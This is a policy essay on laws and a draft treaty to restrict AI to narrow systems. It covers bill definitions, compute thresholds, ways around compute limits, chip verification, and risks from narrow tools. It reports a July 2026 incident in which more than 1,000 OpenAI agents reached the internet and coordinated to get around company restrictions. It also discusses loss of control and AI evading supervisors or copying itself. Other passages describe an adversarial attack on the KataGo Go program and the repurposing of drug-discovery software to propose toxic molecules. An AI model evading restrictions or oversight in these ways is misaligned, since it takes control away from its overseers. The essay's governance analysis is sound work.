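None of these requires a system to be general. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. The acceptable version of the crusher controller, which adjusts three numbers within fixed and tested ranges, modifies its own functions in the ordinary sense of the words. A court might allow both on the ground that neither could lead to superintelligence, but until it ruled, their makers would risk up to 20 years in prison.

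### The dispute over a wide definition

Reason argues that the bill would ban AI that companies already use, citing a press release in which the bill's sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are among the bill's banned characteristics. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

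That last complaint is accurate but less damaging than it sounds. One item on the bill's list covers systems that change themselves, and another covers systems that help build other systems, so the bill covers both routes to an intelligence explosion without needing the term. The problem is how loosely both items are worded.

Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) goes further and argues that the September summary could theoretically ban the software in ordinary computers and smartphones. This is hard to accept, because a phone's calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but not across a broad range of domains. The article also claims that today's AI systems are narrow tools, in which case the definition would not cover them either.

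The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, objected on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he objects to a permanent ban that one country adopts alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

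The sponsors have a reason to cover more than finished superintelligence, because nobody knows which model will be the first that people cannot control, and a narrower law might apply too late. Sanders told Roll Call that it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI would go next. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders' office, cites an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

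The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two supporters of the bill from inside the industry, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer, who was not speaking for the company, thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Covering present models is therefore partly deliberate, and supporters of the plain restriction don't object to it, since they want to forbid general-purpose models anyway. They have more reason to be unhappy that the bill could also forbid some narrow models. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Some of those breakthroughs may come from narrow models that design proteins, and a model that can design a useful protein may also be able to help design a toxin.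 The bill would have a new department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Careful filtering of training data might make some of these models legal, but in others the useful ability may be the same as the dangerous one.

### The British bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with people.

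According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel described superintelligent AI in Parliament as able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. The definition includes none of those abilities, nor does it include intelligence or generality. It might therefore cover a narrow program that only disabled military communications, and exclude a model that outperformed every scientist but posed no threat to the authorities. An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, also required a system to be able to "escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

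Nobody could safely test whether a system can defeat the army, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from its rules on precursors. The bill divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. The main resource is computing power, whose suppliers would have to keep records of their customers. The four skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The accelerant is automated AI research.

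Under the bill, a skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", meaning that the people involved play a "nominal or perfunctory" part or merely carry out the system's directions. The mining company whose managers approve everything their adviser recommends could not claim that people were in control. This definition handles such advisers better than a rule based only on whether the software can act.

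The clause on automated research is weaker. It applies when AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has "specified or approved" them before each important stage. It doesn't repeat the condition that approval must be more than nominal, so the one-click approval that might get around Khanna's bill could get around this clause too. The clause mostly wouldn't cover the AI assistance that METR measured at Anthropic, where staff still direct the work.

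The laboratory could also break the law by doing work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills. Such work counts as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence that carries up to life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the improvement is accidental, a court must still presume that the work carried a substantial risk, but the prosecution must also show that the developer handled that risk unreasonably. Training a better general model tends to improve its hacking and persuasion too, so the bill could halt most progress in general models without withdrawing the ones people already use.

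The UK bill to ban superintelligent AI is unlikely to pass. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that private members' bills usually fail without government support. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that ministers will not support this one but are exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel hopes the bill will force the government to confront the danger. The bill would also require ministers to seek an international agreement.

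### Three systems under each definition

The table applies each definition to three systems. The first is a hypothetical haul-truck controller with locked weights, trained only on road data. The second is a protein-design model that suggests sequences to biologists, who choose the goal and decide what to make. The third is a current chatbot that can also work for hours as an agent, write software and find security flaws.

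| Definition | Haul-truck controller | Protein-design model | Current chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | No | Probably not, since it works only in biology | Yes |
| S. 2938: advanced system | No | No, unless training took over 10^26 operations | Yes, if training took over 10^26 operations |
| S. 2938: superintelligence | No | No | Arguable, and depends partly on whether it can modify itself |
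| S. 5493, summary of 3 September: superintelligence | No | No | Probably |
| S. 5493, as introduced: superintelligence | No | No | Arguable |
| S. 5493, as introduced: precursor | No | Yes, if it could help design a biological weapon | Yes |
| UK bill: superintelligent system | No | No | Probably not |
| UK bill: precursor skill | No | Probably not, while biologists direct it | Yes, for hacking |

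The truck controller passes every test, as expected, but the protein model's result depends on the test. The American list of precursors would ban it because of its subject matter, while the British bill would probably leave it alone because people direct its work. Training compute would not settle whether to restrict it either. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the European indicator, but it does not produce ordinary language, images or video.

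The chatbot's results show how far these texts are from the plain restriction. Only the EU's definition in the table directly tests whether a model is general, and the EU allows general models. The American and British bans depend on how dangerous a system is or how far it surpasses people, so a modest general assistant with none of the listed abilities could remain legal. A law that enforced the plain restriction would need something like the EU's test with the consequences of the American or British ban, and would be much harder to draft.

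### Listing what is banned or what is allowed

S. 5493 lists characteristics that make a system illegal. It also prohibits superintelligence itself and the advanced systems covered by the pause, and everything else remains legal. Such a list is easy to read but goes out of date when a model acquires a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of. The British bill partly solves this by letting a minister add abilities to its list with Parliament's approval, but someone must first recognise the problem.

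If the law instead lists permitted systems, anything new stays illegal until an official approves it. An oversight then delays a product rather than letting a general model through unexamined. This suits the plain restriction better than a list of banned systems, because the restriction allows certain things and forbids the rest.

The list could describe classes of system, such as controllers for vehicles on closed sites, because naming every spam filter and thermostat would make it unmanageable. It could also exempt very small models. The limit for that exemption would have to be far below the European figure of 10^23 FLOP, because Phi-3-mini falls under that figure and is plainly a general chatbot. Companies would lobby to widen the classes, and a class as broad as "office assistance" would let in almost any chatbot. Each class should therefore describe the inputs, outputs and actions a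 system may have as well as the job it does.

### Testing ability or intended use

Intended use is easy to establish because the maker declares it, but the maker can easily misstate it. Even a truthful declaration doesn't stop a customer from using the system for something else. A law that relied on intended use would have treated AI Dungeon as only a game.

Ability is the better test of whether a system is legal, and it should include what the system could do after easy changes. The summary of 3 September covered such changes with the words "can easily be modified". The idea is right, but "easily" could mean an afternoon's work by a student or a year's work by a large company. A statute could refer instead to a fixed budget for modifications, which the regulator would publish each year so that developers knew what to test.

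Intended use still matters when setting the operating limits of an AI system that the law permits. An inspector needs to know whether a truck controller will drive in a fenced mine or on a public road, even though its abilities are the same in both.

### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Under S. 5493, that could mean persuading a jury that some characteristic "could lead to" a kind of machine nobody has built, while experts for each side disagree. A company with good lawyers might win even if its model was dangerous, and a small developer with a harmless model might give up before trial.

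The British presumption about improved skills moves some of this burden to the developer. If a failure to take the precautions set by the government is connected with the risk, the bill also presumes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is a lot to presume when the maximum sentence is life, particularly since a developer may be unable to predict which abilities will improve during training.

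Under a licensing scheme, a regulator would decide whether a system is narrow. The developer would submit evidence about the system's data and the origin of its weights before training, and its test results before deployment. If the evidence was inconclusive, the regulator would refuse the licence, and the developer could appeal. It would be an offence to train or run a system without a licence, or to give false evidence to get one. A prosecutor could prove either offence without asking a jury to decide what leads to superintelligence.

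This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows far more about the system than anyone else, without imprisoning anyone for failing to predict what a network would learn. It could also make small companies do work that adds little safety. The British bill sensibly requires the burden of its own precautions to be in proportion to the risk. Applied to licences, the same rule would let the maker of a truck controller submit a much shorter file than a company selling a mining assistant cut down from a chatbot.

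## Enforcing the boundary

Licensing covers only the developers who apply, so a regulator also needs a way to find those who don't. Nobody outside a data centre can see whether it is training a truck controller or a general chatbot. However, outsiders can count chips and estimate how much electricity they use, so most plans for enforcing a limit rely on training compute:

training compute = n · s · u · t

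where n is the number of chips, s is the speed of each in operations per second, u is the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and t is the time in seconds.

The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100 chip, which does about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A training run of 10^24 operations that used all of it at the same efficiency would take about 11 minutes. Inspectors therefore need to know what large groups of chips are doing as well as where they are.

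### The draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. People could go on using existing chatbots, so the treaty would not confine AI to narrow systems.

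Training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. For larger runs, developers would have to submit their code and give officials access to their data. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. A technical body could exempt safe activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even from the 10^24 limit.

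Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

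At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that it gives the declared result. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Any country could request an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the coalition's council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by protecting whistleblowers, offering them asylum, and letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services. Penalties would begin with sanctions and could escalate to the use of force to stop a project.

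### Telling exempt research from restricted research

Limits on computing power would not last if researchers kept finding ways to need less of it. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. It exempts work on specific applications, including medical diagnosis and industrial automation, that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

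Suppose an inspector visits a mining automation company that has three projects. The first retrains a truck controller to recognise obstacles under snow. The second fine-tunes a public language model to plan maintenance. The third develops a new training method that lets the controller learn from a tenth of the usual data.

The snow project is clearly exempt under Article VIII, and the inspector can confirm this from the training data and the controller's inputs and outputs. The maintenance planner is probably exempt too if the company uses ordinary methods, because the project adapts a general model without advancing general abilities. A restriction to narrow AI would forbid the planner, since it is still a general model. Such a restriction would have to cover what the company builds as well as what its research adds to the field, which is the test in Article VIII.

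The training method is the most dangerous of the three, even though the company only wants better trucks, because it could make general models much cheaper to train if it works equally well on text. The inspector could test this by training two small language models, one with the new method and one with a standard one, and comparing how much data each needs. If the new method also saves data on text, it falls under the restriction. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries like this one.

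But the inspector may never hear about the method, because training a truck controller can take far less than 10^22 FLOP, which requires no approval. The treaty would place auditors in selected high-risk organisations and have officials interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. However, they estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the mining company's engineers are more likely to be among them.

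### What the thresholds catch

The usual estimate for language models, six times the weights times the tokens, also works roughly for a truck controller that uses a similar kind of network, with pieces of sensor data as its tokens. Suppose the controller has 100 million weights and trains on 200 billion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^8) × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The Chinese general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

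6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The general model took about 27,000 times as much computation, so a threshold can easily separate the two. Phi-3-mini and the protein model ESM3 are harder to separate.

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment of a new run this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck controller | Narrow | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2 hours | No approval needed |
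| Phi-3-mini | General | 7.5 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | Allowed with approval |
| ESM3 | Narrow | About 10^24 | 2 years | About at the limit, so it may need an exemption |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6½ years | Prohibited |

The small chatbot would need less scrutiny than the protein model, although the plain restriction would ban the chatbot and probably allow the protein model. No single compute threshold can correct this, because the narrow protein model used about 13 times as much computation as the general chatbot. The EU's compute indicator has the same problem and deals with it through exceptions. Compute is useful for deciding which projects to inspect first, but an inspector still has to examine the data and the finished model to decide whether the model is narrow.

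### A fixed threshold after two years

Better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of eight in two years. A developer who stayed just under the 10^24 FLOP limit could then train a model that would take nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP today.

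Newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5-fold a year, but it mainly measures the cost of running models, so Epoch AI's estimate is better for a training threshold. The highest estimate in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

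| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall over two years | Compute then needed for an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 6× | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8× | 8× | 1.25 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 100× | 10^22 | 1 week |
| MIRI | 60× | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |

At Epoch AI's rate, anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what the treaty now bans. To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut all its limits a hundredfold. Training runs above 10^20 FLOP, including the truck controller's, would then need approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would fall to about a sixth of one H100, so officials would have to inspect ordinary computers. The treaty lets its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but it relies mainly on the ban on research, which is also the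 hardest part to verify.

The decline might be slower under such a treaty even if some research continued. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the measured efficiency gains came from a few changes that help large training runs more than small ones. The modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a cap on large runs would also slow efficiency gains. However, Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also attributes much recent progress to better training data, which can help small developers too.

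### Other ways around a compute limit

A limit on training does not restrict how much computation a finished model uses. A reasoning model can get better results by working on a problem for longer, without further training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if dangerous results need a great deal of computation after training, developers may have to use large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

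Developers can also start from an existing model. The treaty's separate limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP, which is more than it took to train Phi-3-mini. A group with 16 chips could do that much training in about ten weeks without anyone noticing if it split the work into runs of under 10^22 FLOP, although the treaty might count these as a single run. Cheap fine-tuning can also restore abilities that the original developer removed.

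Public models are the hardest to control because running a model takes so few chips. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deletes a model cannot prove this to a rival country, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

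Someone could also spread one training run over many small groups of chips connected by the internet. The treaty limits the memory in unmonitored groups partly to make this harder. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for the traffic this training produces, though a skilled team might disguise it.

This matters more for the plain restriction than for the treaty, because the restriction would also ban running general models that already exist. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it safe to leave those models running because they did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption for the newest models. To stop people from running them, governments would have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large data centres.

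### What inspectors can verify now

The available methods work best on large, declared sites. The table draws mainly on the assessments of Scher and colleagues and Barnett.

| Method | What it can establish now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | The location of data centres with 100,000 H100s, and probably those with 10,000 | Finding 1,000 chips is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be very difficult |
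| Factory and sales records | Where most new chips go | Smuggled chips and older stock may be missing |
| Inspectors on site | Which chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Countries may refuse access to military sites |
| Power and network measurements | Signs that chips are training a model and not just running one | A government might be able to disguise them |
| Monitoring devices built into chips | Little that a rival government would trust | Still prototypes in August 2026 |
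| Review of code and data | Whether a declared project matches its description | Undeclared projects |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Evidence of large secret projects | A few researchers with ordinary computers may escape notice |

Slow network cables are a simple alternative to the unfinished devices. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one did. Inspectors could therefore limit connection speeds to let chips run models but not train them. This would help enforce the treaty, but it would not show whether the models already running were narrow.

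Governments also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which countries keep adding chips. In one example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up secretly with a paused leader. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs less than six months because it has more computing power by then. These figures assume, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months, but the mechanism is plausible. The draft treaty allows the coalition to cap chip production, which could slow this process.

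### Resilience as an alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole approach. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures and that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the institute, argues more fully against limiting who may have advanced AI.

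Some argue that limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent. Its basic methods are public, and other countries can match the best models within months. To keep control, governments would have to restrict public models and then research, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still make those restrictions ineffective. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime.

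Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair weaknesses in their software. They point out that programs have long found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download those programs, and defenders used them to make software safer. Governments could guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

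Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage for a while. They also consider the concentrated chip supply a usable bottleneck. It is a weaker bottleneck than uranium, because people can copy a finished model but not a bomb's fuel, but it does limit who can train the largest models.

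The objection that others catch up within months is strongest against a limit that one country adopts alone. Rivals catch up quickly partly because they learn from the leader. In Gan's example, the country that is behind initially gets 81% of its progress this way, although that figure comes from fitting the model to assumed catch-up times rather than from measurement. If every leading country stopped, the others would have less to copy.

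Resilience also mainly addresses the misuse of AI by people. Better software security would make it harder for an uncontrolled AI system to spread, but it would not correct the system's goal or keep it from improving its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a loss of control is unlikely and reject the idea of a very rapid takeoff. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to accept inspections of every large data centre, but relying on repairs made afterwards makes little sense for anyone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously.

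A treaty that slowed AI development would be compatible with building defences against misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" to build those defences. A treaty could lengthen that time, but governments would still need the defences because public models released before the treaty would remain in use.

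## Checking a single narrow system for catastrophic risk

A regulator that knows a system is narrow still has to decide whether it is safe. Narrowness is good evidence of safety, but a system can be narrow, locked and supervised and still do enormous harm while performing its one task.

### Why narrow systems are easier to check

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, advise police forces to use a narrow tool wherever one can do the job. They argue that most of the work of building a narrow tool also helps to check it. To build a face-matching program, developers must define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups, look for gaps in the training data and find out which inputs change the result. Because other forces use similar programs for the same task, evidence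 from one force is useful to others.

There is much less to measure in a general model that summarises witness statements. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. An officer can find the omission only by reading the original statement, which is the work the model was supposed to save. With a face match, an officer can add information the program lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in hospital that day.

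Relins and Birks also note that narrow tools are slow and expensive to build, so inspectors can keep up with them, whereas putting a general model to a new use takes only a prompt. This advantage may not last, because AI that writes software could make narrow tools cheap to build too. They cite several narrow tools that have led to unfair treatment, and don't claim that such tools are always safe.

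Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws similar advice from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and rules cause accidents together. Software is not limited by physical materials, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case of this and suggests simpler models for many kinds of safety-critical work.

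For the same reason, a system's narrowness is only limited evidence that it is safe. Dobbe stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, and that a reliable component may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Weather models are often wrong, but pilots cope because they train for sudden changes. A face-recognition program can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people. An inspector who tests only the model would therefore overestimate the risk from the weather model and underestimate the risk from the face-recognition program.

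### Misuse in chemistry and biology

A narrow tool can be easy to redirect to a harmful use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did this while preparing a talk on misuse for an arms control conference. Its drug-discovery software normally penalised toxic molecules, and the company changed it to reward them. Within hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent.

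The researchers made none of the molecules, so, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, they showed how easily the software could be redirected, not that the new molecules were toxic. But the ease is what matters for the restriction, because the software had no general abilities and no wrong goal of its own. The researchers said they had never before thought of the possibility of misuse.

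Biological models have since become much more capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes models that design working proteins unlike any in nature. Other models have designed whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works, and the need for laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier.

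Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but a narrow system such as a protein model lacks this safeguard because it receives only sequences and structures, which reveal nothing about the user's purpose. Some developers have instead left dangerous data out of training. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers restored part of the missing ability in one such model by training it further, and that testers obtained hazardous proteins from ESM3 even though its developers had filtered its data.

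The remaining safeguards are outside the model, and the most important is control over who can use it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best biological tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how freely available it was, so developers were apparently no more likely to keep riskier tools closed.

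A protein design is only information until someone makes the molecule, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can act as a check by screening their orders. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this check with four such companies. They used public design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins and ran the sequences through the screening software. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's page on the work, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The team then wrote software updates that greatly improved detection, but further advances in design will probably require more updates.

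Until recently, screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States. A Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), describes a policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must check their customers and screen orders. The government will phase it in over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but noted that it does not cover researchers without federal funding.

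The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the rules to those without federal grants. One bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department regulate the security of DNA synthesis. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

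Narrowness does reduce misuse by limiting who can carry it out. A protein model won't teach a beginner what to design or how to work in a laboratory, while a chatbot can explain a great deal. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. In a separate trial of physical laboratory work with 153 people, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference. The plain restriction would remove the chatbots that can advise beginners, but experts could still use protein models.

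### A hidden weakness in a superhuman Go program

Even honest users can't rely on a narrow system that has an undiscovered weakness. The clearest example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself and examines many possible continuations before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to its weights. The attacker started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

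The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

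The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

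KataGo's developer responded by training the program on examples of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, first against the original attack and then against attackers trained to beat each defence. The last column gives the results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Games won by a new attacker |
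|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, with less search | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program that had trained for nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones, in variations that a person could easily defend against. The program had learned to stop particular versions of the ring attack without learning what they had in common.

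These results weaken the case for measurable outputs. A thousand ordinary games without a loss would suggest that KataGo loses less than about 0.3% of the time, but only against similar opponents. Similarly, a truck's safety record covers only the roads, weather and behaviour the truck has encountered. Someone trying to cause a collision would look for conditions outside that record, and an unusual storm could produce them by chance.

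Narrowness still helped. Go has fixed rules and a clear result, so the researchers could find the weakness, measure it and check each repair. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended uses. For a narrow system, a regulator should require a team to search deliberately for failures, as Wang and colleagues did, and a separate safeguard that doesn't rely on the model. For example, a simple circuit that can stop a truck makes a hidden weakness in the truck's vision much less dangerous.

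### Working correctly in a dangerous role

Some systems are most dangerous when they work as intended. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list ways in which AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. They sort these by how powerful the AI is and by whose decisions or mistakes cause the catastrophe. Several of them need no general AI:

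- A failure or a malicious program disables critical infrastructure.
- Narrow AI helps people develop biological or other weapons of mass destruction.
- A commander gives a robot army the wrong order.
- Swarms of armed drones start an arms race or an accidental war.
- A warning or planning system contributes to a nuclear war.
- A government uses AI to gain decisive military power or to watch everyone.

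Turchin and Denkenberger think small armed drones are more likely to destabilize the world than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves. They leave the probabilities to later work, so the list is more useful for deciding which uses to examine than for judging how dangerous each one is.

A very accurate narrow model for detecting nuclear attacks could meet its specification perfectly and still be far too unreliable to launch missiles. Suppose it checks satellite data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would give a false alarm about every two years. If real attacks happened once a century, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

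Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that quick human intervention prevented war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false and did not report it as an attack. A faster automatic response would have given him no chance to make that judgement.

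Human supervision offers less protection when the supervisors intend the harm. A government that uses drones to kill its opponents is still in control of the drones, and a more accurate targeting model would make the harm worse. The plain restriction would permit such a model if a person approved each strike. Preventing this kind of catastrophe requires laws about weapons and the use of force as well as a limit on generality.

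### Which dangers narrowness reduces

Misuse is when someone deliberately uses a system to do harm. In an accident, the system does harm that nobody intended, but people can still correct it or switch it off, unlike in a loss of control. Dobbe notes that the first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, classed both loss of control and ordinary reliability problems as malfunctions. It is better to separate them here because narrowness affects them differently.

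Narrowness reduces the risk of losing control more than other risks, because a system that knows only about roads or proteins cannot plan to evade its supervisors. Turchin and Denkenberger's table is consistent with this, since it lists no catastrophes from wrong goals until AI reaches at least human level. But a narrow computer virus could spread too widely for anyone to shut down, even if it did not understand what it was doing. It could spread as identical copies, without modifying itself. A rule for narrow systems should therefore also forbid them to copy themselves to other machines.

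Accidents are easier to study and contain in a narrow system, but serious weaknesses can remain, as they did in the Go-playing program KataGo. A narrow system can also be misused in fewer ways, since nobody can use a truck controller to write malicious software or design a toxin. But a tool built for a dangerous field can still help someone do the worst thing possible in that field.

### Questions for judging one system

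The table applies these distinctions to a locked haul-truck controller and to a model that designs proteins. It covers only the risks of each system by itself, although several systems that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination.

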